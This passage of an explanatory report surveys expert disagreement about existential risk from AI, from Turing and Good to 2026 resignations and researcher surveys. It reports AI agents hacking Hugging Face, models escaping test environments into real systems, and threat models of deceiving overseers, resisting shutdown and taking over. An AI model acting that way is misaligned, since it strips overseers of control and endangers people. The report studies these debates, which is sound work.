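# How AI researchers treat minority views on the risks of advanced AI, and whom they invite to speak

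## What counts as a minority view on the risks of advanced AI?

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers disagree about whether future systems could kill everyone or permanently take control of the future away from humanity. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) begins with the computer scientists Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. Which of them holds the minority view depends on whose opinions one counts.

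### Existential risk, catastrophic risk and P(doom)

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on a very large scale, such as a million deaths, that need not end humanity. People often confuse the two, which causes trouble because someone can take large harms from AI seriously and still dismiss extinction. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) accepts that AI already does harm and carries many real risks, but he calls the end-of-the-world scenarios absurd.

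P(doom) is the informal name for a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Nobody has a scientific way to work out the odds, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out. Some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation. In 2023 Paul Christiano, who works on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend), gave two estimates that could each be reported as his P(doom): about 50% that humanity will have irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, and about 20% that AI will take over.

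Time spans vary too. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic, was talking about the next ten years when he put the odds of human extinction above 10%. Some surveys have asked about the next hundred. And some people give a probability that assumes superhuman AI gets built, while others fold in the chance that it never does. Leaving aside disasters that would not need superhuman AI, the two figures are related like this:

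P(doom) = P(superhuman AI is built) × P(doom, if it is built)

Someone who gives 50% to the first factor and 40% to the second arrives at a P(doom) of 20%. Someone who thinks superhuman AI would certainly be fatal, but sees only a 20% chance that anyone builds it, arrives at the same P(doom) while disagreeing about both factors.

### The argument behind the worry

Developers train AI systems instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, so a system can end up with goals that nobody intended. Staying switched on and having resources would help a system achieve almost any goal. A capable enough system with the wrong goal might therefore deceive its overseers and resist correction, and people might be unable to regain control.

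*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists three conditions for a loss of control. An AI system must have the capabilities to undermine human control, it must have a propensity to use them that way, and people must deploy it where it has the access and opportunity to do so. Most of the disagreement is about one or another of these conditions. A sceptic may doubt that AI will ever be capable enough, or may expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at a level that would allow a loss of control.

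### The main positions and who holds them

**Near-certain extinction.** Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026) describes as a self-taught theorist, has argued for two decades that a sufficiently powerful AI would wipe out humanity. He and Nate Soares make that case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In Kaste's (2025) report on the book for the American broadcaster NPR, Soares warned that time is running out to stop such a system. Both are close to certain that humanity will die out if superhuman AI is built, and they campaign because they think people can still decide not to build it. Yampolskiy also belongs here, though Field puts his estimate of the risk at 99% and Axios puts it at 99.99%, which is the difference between one chance in a hundred of survival and one in ten thousand.

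**Substantial risk.** Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun for their work on neural networks, think the danger is large enough to act on but far from certain. Hinton usually puts it at 10% to 20%, though he has said his own impression, before allowing for other researchers' opinions, is above 50%. He told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". Bengio gave about 20% in 2023.

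**Near-zero risk.** LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he does not worry "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. The interview came a few months after OpenAI's AI agents autonomously hacked the AI company Hugging Face. He thought the agents had done what people asked them to do, inside badly designed, leaky sandboxes (sealed environments meant to contain them), and that better engineering would have prevented the hack. He therefore denies that the incident points towards extinction. In terms of the three conditions above, he blames the deployment and sees no sign of a propensity.

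**AI as normal technology.** The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are often grouped with LeCun, but their view is different. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, count electricity and the internet as "normal", so a normal technology can have an enormous effect on society. They reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species, autonomous and potentially superintelligent. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, likewise stresses that they never called AI boring or unimportant. Much of their argument is about speed. In slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan distinguishes between inventing a method, building products with it, and the slower spread of those products through society, and he sees a big gap between models and products.

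*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, disputes six theses of the view that AI is a "normal" technology. Among them are that advanced AI will diffuse slowly, that AI progress has strict speed limits, and that control without alignment is enough to keep the risk down. If the critics are right about the first two, society won't have the time to adapt that the "normal" view assumes.

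Emily Bender, a linguist, and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist formerly at Google, argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that companies already do with existing systems, such as discrimination, surveillance and the exploitation of workers. They also argue that it flatters those companies by making their products sound more powerful than they are. Researchers who share this view make up much of the AI ethics community, as distinct from the AI safety community, which works mainly on preventing severe harm from advanced AI. The boundary between the two communities is not always sharp. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) treat the usual picture of two hostile camps as a caricature and describe how the two are alike and how they differ.

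Accelerationists believe that AI development should go faster and that most proposed limits do more harm than good. The best-known accelerationist is Marc Andreessen, head of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. eNCA reports that he and his allies accuse people who warn of doom of being a front for companies that want regulation to crush their rivals.

**A worthy successor.** Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI market-research firm, argues that humanity should aim to build a machine intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it decide the future instead of humanity. He would still consider it a disaster if a mindless system killed everyone. He has held a symposium called "Worthy Successor". Richard Sutton, who won a Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning (training by reward), has also argued that people should prepare for succession by AI instead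 of resisting it.

These seven positions address different questions, so they can't be placed on a single scale from fear to confidence. Yudkowsky, Hinton and LeCun are estimating how likely a disaster is. Andreessen is mainly arguing about what to do, Bender and Gebru about what to pay attention to, and Faggella about what to value. Someone can therefore hold several of these positions at once, including combinations that look odd to outsiders. For example, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, sees a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and runs one of the companies building the technology.

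Sources differ even on how many camps there are. eNCA describes two and a cautious middle, but omits the AI ethics community. *AI Triad*, from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, listed three for a public discussion in 2025, the third being sceptics who stress existing inequality. McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, describes a range of competing voices and ideologies. A reader who knew only eNCA's account could not call Bender's view a minority one, because eNCA does not include it.

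### A minority of which group?

Whether a view is a minority view depends on which group is counted. Forlini calls LeCun the only one of the three 2018 Turing Award winners who is not deeply concerned about the risks of AI. That puts him in the minority among three eminent people, but it is little evidence of what others who work on AI think.

Field's survey gives a better comparison. He asked AI professionals how far they agreed, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), that "catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". Safety researchers averaged 1.57. Academics, most of whom Field found through papers at a large machine-learning conference, averaged 3.27, and people in industry averaged 3.57, both above the midpoint. So the belief that the risks are not overstated is close to standard among the safety researchers, while the academics lean slightly against it.

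The sample is small. Field wrote to 1,090 people and about one in ten replied. The safety researchers, at most ten or so, came mostly from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge, which also funded the study. Probably only seven of them answered these questions, since each of their averages is a whole number of sevenths. A gap of well over a point and a half on a five-point scale is hard to attribute to chance alone, but the figure of 1.57 is too uncertain to quote as the opinion of a profession.

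Field did not survey the public, so the evidence here comes from the reaction to a resignation. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned with a post accusing the leading companies of gambling with people's lives. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) counted over 110 million views and described an online panic as millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely debate the odds of human extinction. Hubinger supported Coxon and gave his own estimate of more than 10% within a decade. Axios explains that inside a lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. People outside hear it as they would if an aircraft maker's head of safety gave the same number. The episode shows that a position one group discusses routinely can shock another, but views on a post measure attention, so they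 don't show what share of the public agrees with Hubinger.

A view can also be in the minority within the AI safety community. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) draws on 17 interviews with AI safety experts about which views are consensus, contested or fringe in their own community. The interviewer asked them because many of these opinions have not been written down. A person can agree with most of the safety community on a view that only a minority of machine-learning researchers hold, yet be in the minority within the safety community on a narrower question, such as whether to stop development outright.

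### Rare, badly supported, offensive

People who call a view "fringe" may mean that it is rare, badly supported or offensive. A view is rare if few members of the group hold it, which can be checked by counting. It is badly supported if the evidence and arguments don't justify its holders' confidence in it, and judging that requires going through the arguments. It is offensive if people find it insulting or morally repugnant, whether or not it is true.

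About a third of Field's respondents agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", so the belief isn't rare. But among those who knew the idea of scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), only 15% agreed, compared with 41% of the rest. This gap is a reason to examine the belief more closely, but it doesn't refute it, since people who already worry about control are the most likely to read about scalable oversight.

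Few people share Yampolskiy's 99.99% estimate of the probability of doom, but the stronger objection is that nobody has evidence that could distinguish 99.99% from 95%. The same objection applies to very low estimates, such as 0.01%. LeCun says any estimate would be a wild guess, but he also describes doom as "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

The successor view offends many people because it treats the end of human rule, and perhaps of human beings, as an acceptable loss. Part of it is a value judgement, which no experiment could confirm or refute. But 57% of Field's respondents agreed with its starting premise, that some AIs, now or in the future, may have a welfare that people should care about. Most people who accept that premise presumably stop well short of Faggella's conclusion. Someone who rejects the entire view as too repugnant to discuss would also be dismissing a question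 that over half of these respondents take seriously.

### Controversial for what?

People similarly confuse two kinds of controversial speaker. Some are controversial for a claim about AI, as Yudkowsky and LeCun are, and others for something else, such as remarks about race, their politics, or their treatment of colleagues. In the first case, a listener can test the disputed claim by hearing the speaker's reasoning and questioning it. In the second, whether the complaint is justified and whether the talk about AI is right are separate questions.

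Within days, Coxon faced both criticism of his claims and personal attacks. Marcus disputed his claim that humanity might not be here in five years. He also distinguished what Coxon knew from experience, which was how people at the two companies think, from what was speculation or outside his expertise. Other critics spread falsehoods about how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic and portrayed him, without real evidence, as a Democratic operative. Marcus defended him against those attacks, even though he thinks Coxon is wrong about extinction.

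Disputes often shift from the claim to the person making it. LeCun told Forlini that many people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", by which he meant effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and that funds much AI safety work. He also called Amodei "deluded" and "crazy". It is fair to ask whether a movement's money and loyalties have shaped its members' beliefs, but that is a separate question from whether a superhuman AI would escape control. With a speaker like Faggella, the claim is harder to separate from the person because the claim about AI is itself what offends people.

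## How did the fear of losing control of AI move from the margin to the centre of the field?

Some of the most respected people in computing worried about losing control of AI before AI was much of a field. In 1951 Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, asked where people would be if a machine could think more intelligently than they did. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes his answer that even if people kept the machines subservient, for instance by "turning off the power at strategic moments", humans should feel greatly humbled as a species.

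I. J. Good was a statistician who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes. In a lecture at IBM, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), he predicted an "explosion" once a machine could design a better machine. He thought it would lead either to a utopia or to "the extermination of the human race".

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, set out the reasoning behind this fear. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones still, and people would soon be far behind. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell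 them how to keep it under control.

The argument leaves open how fast the explosion would happen. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, progress could be slow. In 1965 neither Good nor anyone else had data on this. But he was an established researcher, and according to History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, he held research posts at Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory when the paper came out.

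### How the subject became an embarrassment

Over the next decades AI researchers repeatedly promised more than they delivered, and funders withdrew much of their money in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s. Talk of human-level machines came to sound like the overselling that had caused the cuts. Many researchers preferred narrower names for their work, such as machine learning.

David Krueger, an AI researcher who worries that AI could cause human extinction, entered the field near the end of this period. In *Facing AI extinction*, an April 2023 essay for *New Scientist*, he recalls knowing the arguments that AI systems would seek power and resist shutdown, and assuming that his colleagues must have good reasons not to worry. After ten years he concluded that they were unworried mainly for cultural and historical reasons. He writes that by 2012 most researchers had stopped asking what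 would happen if they succeeded, and that when outsiders raised the question again, researchers were too quick to dismiss them as ignorant.

Krueger is explaining his opponents' opinion, and they might explain it differently. A long run of failed predictions is a good reason to think that human-level AI is far away, but it gives little reason to think that such AI would be easy to control.

The best record of expert opinion from those years comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society. In 2008 its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, convened a panel on the long-term future of AI. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni, who both later became well-known sceptics of extinction risk from AI. The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where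 molecular biologists had discussed the dangers of recombinant DNA in 1975.

In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about large-scale loss of control. They treated the fear of catastrophe and the hope of utopia as two versions of a "radical" outlook popular with futurists, science-fiction authors and the public. The panel suggested telling people outside the field that such outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. It also saw value in more research on understanding and verifying how complex systems behave, and some members wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion".

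This advice is a little odd, because the group already wanted to reassure the public that an intelligence explosion was unlikely, while Horvitz and Selman still expected technical work to improve the understanding of how likely it was. The closest thing to an argument in their interim report is that progress had been gradual and that AI scientists themselves found its pace somewhat disappointing. In 2009 that was decent evidence against urgency, but it had no bearing on what would happen if the pace changed.

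In *Intelligence Explosion*, slides for a talk given about five years later, Selman recalled that the warnings had come from outside AI and that the general sentiment at the time was that they were too alarmist. He thought a good fraction of AI researchers had since changed their minds, mainly because machine perception had started to work after more than fifty years. Much of the earlier research on planning and reasoning had assumed that a machine would somehow receive a description of its surroundings, but systems were now beginning to see and hear for themselves. Much of this progress came from deep learning, which trains large neural networks on large amounts of data. Many researchers had given up on neural networks before deep learning succeeded.

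If Selman is right, evidence about AI's capabilities moved opinion at this step. That evidence made human-level AI look closer but did not show that anyone would lose control of it. Selman also saw no consensus among researchers on what to do.

### Outsiders, insiders and a letter that almost anyone could sign

In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about machines much more intelligent than people in practically every field. He argued that such a machine could pursue badly chosen goals with disastrous and irreversible results, and that people should start working on the problem long before anyone could build one. Many AI researchers dismissed the book as philosophy. Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates voiced similar fears at about the same time and got far more attention than the researchers did.

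The writer Ramez Naam objected in Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) that, as far as he knew, none of those three had worked substantially with AI. He turned instead to Etzioni, by then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, who thought the popular dystopian vision wrong because it "equates intelligence with autonomy".

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied to sceptics in Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* with a list of AI researchers who had spoken strongly about extreme risk or a coming singularity. He included only very prestigious ones, such as full professors with many highly cited papers. He also complained that the sceptics had first asked to hear from someone more reputable than people on internet forums, then asked for AI researchers once Hawking and Gates had spoken up. Alexander's list showed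 that some researchers in the field shared the worry, but not how many, since he had picked the names for their opinions.

Stuart Russell was the hardest person for the sceptics to dismiss. He had co-written the field's standard textbook and had been speaking publicly about the problem since 2013. Even so, some deep-learning researchers gave his views less weight because they associated him with the older, pre-neural-network kind of AI.

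In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, brought AI researchers together with Bostrom, Musk and others at a closed meeting in Puerto Rico. The institute also published an open letter on research priorities for "robust and beneficial" AI. Korbonits (2015), in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, noted that LeCun, Hinton, Bengio and Etzioni had signed the letter alongside Bostrom, Hawking and Musk, and called it neither alarmist nor reactionary.

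The letter's mildness explains why people signed it. The signatories asked for research on how to get the benefits of AI while avoiding its pitfalls, and even someone who thought the idea of extinction absurd could agree to that. So the letter is poor evidence that the field had accepted Bostrom's view. But it did make safety a respectable research topic, and Musk gave $10 million for such work.

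In the same year Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese technology company Baidu, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He meant that the problem was too far off for anyone to do useful work on it, a claim about timing that could go out of date. People still quote the remark as if he had called the danger impossible, though Mars could become overcrowded one day.

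### What Etzioni asked, and what he concluded

In March 2016 AAAI sent a one-question anonymous survey to 193 of its Fellows on Etzioni's behalf. Fellows are researchers whom the society honours for significant and sustained contributions, usually over at least ten years. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reproduces the question, which began with Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and ended with "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty Fellows (41%) replied.

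| Answer | Share | Number of Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the results that September in *MIT Technology Review*. According to the headline, experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. He had not asked them about a threat, so his conclusion depended on another premise, that 25 years was "beyond the foreseeable horizon". On that premise, the 74 Fellows who had answered "more than 25 years" or "never" could all be counted as seeing no threat.

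In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Dafoe and Russell rejected Etzioni's premise that experts who think superintelligence is more than 25 years away are not worried about it. Russell had himself answered "more than 25 years" in the survey, so by Etzioni's reasoning he was not worried either. Bostrom also expected later dates than the typical expert, and his book does not depend on superintelligence being near. Dafoe and Russell argued that a danger decades away can still need work now, and that by Etzioni's logic people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. They pointed out that the same answers would have supported a headline saying that 75% of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable.

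They were right about this. Another weakness of the question was that it allowed only one date. A Fellow who saw a 30% chance of superintelligence within 25 years would still have chosen "more than 25 years", and 30% is a high chance for something that might be fatal.

Dafoe and Russell's counter-evidence is weaker than they made it sound. Bostrom had surveyed the hundred most-cited AI researchers, and more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level machine intelligence would be "on balance bad" or an existential catastrophe. But only 29 of the hundred replied, and "on balance bad" includes outcomes much less severe than extinction. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) also used a survey of top-cited AI scientists, to support the safer conclusion that these scientists expected human-level AI this century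 and found the date very hard to predict.

Etzioni answered in November. He apologised for having quoted an anonymous AAAI Fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said that Bostrom had accepted an apology by email. He did not withdraw his conclusion, but he agreed with his critics that scientists should use data to assess claims about the risk, whereas the 2009 panel had planned to reassure the public. Another survey that year asked researchers directly about bad outcomes. Their median answer was a 5% chance that AI would be extremely bad on net, according to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*.

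Also in 2016, Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and several colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They broke the worry into practical problems, such as a system that causes damage as a side effect of its task or finds a way to collect its reward without doing the task. Researchers could study these problems in small systems and publish the results in the usual places. From then on, young researchers could work on safety without having to say they believed AI might end the world. This probably did more for the subject's standing than any of the lists of names.

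### 2023: eminent converts and a quiet conference

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the more capable GPT-4 in March 2023. Later that month the Future of Life Institute published a second, more forceful open letter. Its signatories, including Bengio, Russell and Musk, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They asked whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilisation. No leading laboratory announced a pause.

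Some people still found the subject funny. Krueger describes a White House press conference at about that time where a reporter asked whether it was "crazy" to worry that literally everyone on Earth would die because of AI, and the press secretary could not keep a straight face.

In May Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers. He told the *New York Times* that he used to think machines more intelligent than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. At the end of the month the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

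The signatories in 2015 had not needed to mention extinction, but the new statement was entirely about it. It gave no probability and did not explain how extinction would happen or what anyone should do, so people who disagreed on all of that could sign together. Hinton had changed his view after watching language models do things he had not expected so soon, and his change of view influenced many others.

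Most working researchers may not have been thinking about existential risk. Sara Hooker, who then led the research laboratory of the AI company Cohere, said in 2023 that it had been a "fringe topic" at ICLR, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. Her remark is compatible with the signatures, because researchers go to conferences to present their current work, and someone who fears extinction can still present a paper on image recognition. A list of famous signatories also doesn't show what the several thousand attendees believed.

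Ng (2023), who had signed neither letter, wrote in *Existential Risk?* that he struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction. He cited the view of the Stanford computer scientist Christopher Manning that a "large, quiet majority" of the AI community did not share the fears of a loud safety crowd, though Ng gave no count. The new wave of fear reminded him of the warnings by Musk, Gates and Hawking a decade before, but it felt more intense, and this time prominent scientists had joined in.

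Because he had high regard for some of those scientists, Ng felt an ethical responsibility to make sure he understood the risk. He said he would talk to people who might explain it to him, and asked readers to suggest others. Hinton and Bengio's prestige made Ng think he might have missed an argument, which nobody had managed to do in 2015, but it did not persuade him that the danger was real.

### September 2026: people inside the companies speak up

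Within about a week of each other in the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their models had escaped from test environments and got into real computer systems without permission. Both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and other safeguards, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Sceptics could no longer call the fear of losing control entirely hypothetical, though how much of it had become real is disputed. LeCun blamed leaky sandboxes, and the security experts in Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* (2026) thought the incidents called for tighter oversight, not panic.

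On 8 September Jacob Coxon, aged 27, resigned from Anthropic in a series of posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He said this was not a marketing stunt, and that executives and senior researchers chose their words to sound sensible in the press but admitted their fear in private.

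Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, distinguishes Coxon's claims from the summaries in circulation. Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they were under, not fake. He said researchers saw the hazards but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped, and he thought private companies should not make that decision alone. Chivers (2026), in *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'*, reports Coxon's view that Anthropic raced because it believed it was the only responsible laboratory. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, objects that Coxon did not say what anyone should do about the danger.

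Other researchers had resigned over safety before, and Coxon was not especially eminent, but this time colleagues who still worked at the companies publicly backed him within hours. Hubinger, who had shocked many people outside the field by putting the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%, wrote that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) included his view that current risks were low, which many others left out. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on scalable oversight, added that more senior employees were generally more concerned.

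Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected nine such warnings from people at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. According to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of research, Aidan Clark, wrote hours before Coxon's posts that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast.

More experienced researchers also voiced this fear. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Christiano now saw "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Christiano had been giving estimates for years, but his warning about the near term was new. Hinton told the BBC it was "not unreasonable" to put the chance of human extinction from AI in the next ten years at 10%.

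That week they reported what they and their colleagues believed, without presenting a new experiment or argument. How much weight those beliefs deserve depends on whether these people know something outsiders don't. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, found the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise" but still thought it reckless to ignore people who work with unreleased models. Their access to those models is a reasonable ground for wanting to see the evidence, but a weaker one for adopting Hubinger's number, which he offered as a personal estimate and whose reasoning nobody could check.

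### The dismissals

Two days after the resignation, reporters asked President Trump whether he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction. He replied, "No, I don't have any" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*). He was concerned that the United States might lose the race with China, though he thought it was about a year ahead. Senator Bernie Sanders drew the opposite conclusion from that week's events and promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

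Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips for training advanced AI, put the chance that AI would end the world by 2030 at 0%, according to *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears* (Revell, 2026). His explanation of why AI leaders were frightening the public became the title of an article, *'They must be doing it for ulterior reasons'* (Hong, 2026). When the podcaster Ezra Klein raised Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20%, Huang said that it was "not grounded on science", and that "just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific". He also called the doomers' track record horrible and argued that such talk is itself harmful because it could scare young people out of going to college.

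Huang is right that an eminent person's guess is still a guess, and Hinton does not claim otherwise, as Scribner (2026) points out in *Enough predictions*. But no research supports Huang's 0% either. The two men were also talking about different periods. Someone could rule out the end of the world by 2030 and still accept Hinton's 10% within a decade, if they thought most of the danger came after 2030.

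### Talk of a limit

In early October, executives from the leading laboratories met heads of non-profits, government officials and a few journalists in Berkeley for The Curve, an annual AI conference. Several speakers said that people might want to limit how intelligent a future system is allowed to become, according to Newsroom America's *At The Curve, Calls to Cap How Smart AI Is Allowed to Get* (2026), which summarises a report by the technology newsletter Platformer. Such a limit could amount to a de facto ban on superhuman AI, depending on how far the laboratories took it.

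Platformer attributed the new urgency to the continuing fallout from OpenAI's agents hacking Hugging Face, and to posts by OpenAI and Anthropic on their progress towards recursive self-improvement. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems research and train their own successors, which is close to what Good described in 1965 and what the AAAI panel doubted in 2009.

The report warrants some caution. The sessions took place under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what was said but not who said it, so outsiders cannot tell how senior the speakers were or how many agreed. The conference also draws people who already take advanced AI seriously. The speakers gave few details of what a limit would involve. Enforcing one would take powers that no laboratory or single country has, and the American government opposed such restrictions. Still, the AAAI panel was also a selected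 group, and its members had advised colleagues to explain to the public why they felt comfortable.

The argument over whether this fear is warranted continued. In November the psychologist Steven Pinker published *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), a long essay against predictions of AI doom. He had already expressed scepticism in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. That autumn Alexander, who puts the probability of extinction by AI between one in five and one in three, had challenged him to a public debate with money at stake. Pinker declined, saying that competitive debates are a poor way to seek the truth, and wrote the essay instead.

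Pinker opens with "AI 2027", a scenario that Alexander wrote with the AI Futures Project, in which a superintelligent AI releases biological weapons and kills almost everyone. He observes that 2027 was only about six weeks away. When Alexander and his co-authors published the scenario in April 2025, 2027 was their most likely year, and their median estimates were somewhat later. In the passage Pinker quotes, the killing happens in mid-2030. An uneventful 2027 would count against their timing, as the slow decades before 2009 had counted against earlier forecasts, but it would not settle whether people could lose control of AI.

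## What do surveys of researchers show about which views are rare?

The people who signed the open letters or spoke up in September 2026 chose to do so, so counting them gives little idea of how many researchers agree with them. Surveyors at least choose whom to ask, although some of those people may not answer.

### Asking for a probability

The figures people quote most often come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. They wrote to researchers who had published in the previous year at one of five large AI conferences or in a leading journal. Between 5 and 24 October 2023, 2,778 people, 15% of those contacted, took part. Grace and several colleagues work at AI Impacts, which also ran the 2016 survey with the median answer of 5%.

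Respondents had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, would exist at some point. They then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each person also received one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

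| Outcome | Answers | Share who gave it at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" in the long run, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 38% |
| Future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 41% |

More people gave at least a 10% chance to extinction from losing control of AI than to extinction from AI advances in general, even though the first is one form of the second and so can't be more likely. Chance could explain the four-point gap, since different people answered the two questions. If the gap is real, it comes from the wording, because people tend to rate an outcome as more likely when the question describes how it could happen.

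For the "extremely bad" outcome, Grace and colleagues report a median of 5% and a mean of 9%. Researchers can disagree widely and still have a median of 5%. Suppose seven researchers answer 0%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 10% and 35%. The median is the middle answer, 5%, and the mean is the total divided by seven, 63/7 = 9%. Only one of them answered 5%, and three answered at least 10%. If the most worried researcher moved from 35% to 98%, the mean would double to 18%, but the median would stay at 5%.

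The published figures also limit how common near-certainty can be. Among respondents, 58% gave the extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 5%, including 38% who gave it at least 10%. If every respondent had given the lowest probability consistent with those figures, the mean would be 4.8%, about four percentage points below the reported mean. Each 1% of respondents who answered 90% instead of 10% would raise the mean by 0.8 points, so even allowing for rounding, no more than about 6% can have answered 90% or higher. Yudkowsky's and Yampolskiy's view is therefore rare among these researchers.

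Low estimates are much more common, with 42% giving less than 5%. It is harder to tell how many share LeCun's view that the chance is effectively zero, but at most 36% answered exactly zero, because the other 64% gave some probability to both the best and worst outcomes.

About 68% of the researchers surveyed thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group still saw at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction.

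### Asking for the main worry

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports what looks like the opposite. The team, at University College London (UCL), wrote to 99,516 people chosen at random from people who had written AI papers posted to an online repository between January 2020 and February 2024. The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024, and the team analysed 4,260 responses. One open-ended question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

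Of the 3,718 people who wrote an answer, 3% (about 110) named existential risk. The researchers sorted the answers into 51 categories, so even the most common worry, malicious use, was named by only 10.6%. Misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%) came next.

The 3% is probably a little low as a count of people who mainly fear losing control of AI, because another 4% of answers went into a separate category for alignment and control. Someone who fears an engineered pandemic may have been counted under malicious use. Even adding all of the alignment answers to the existential ones gives 7% at most.

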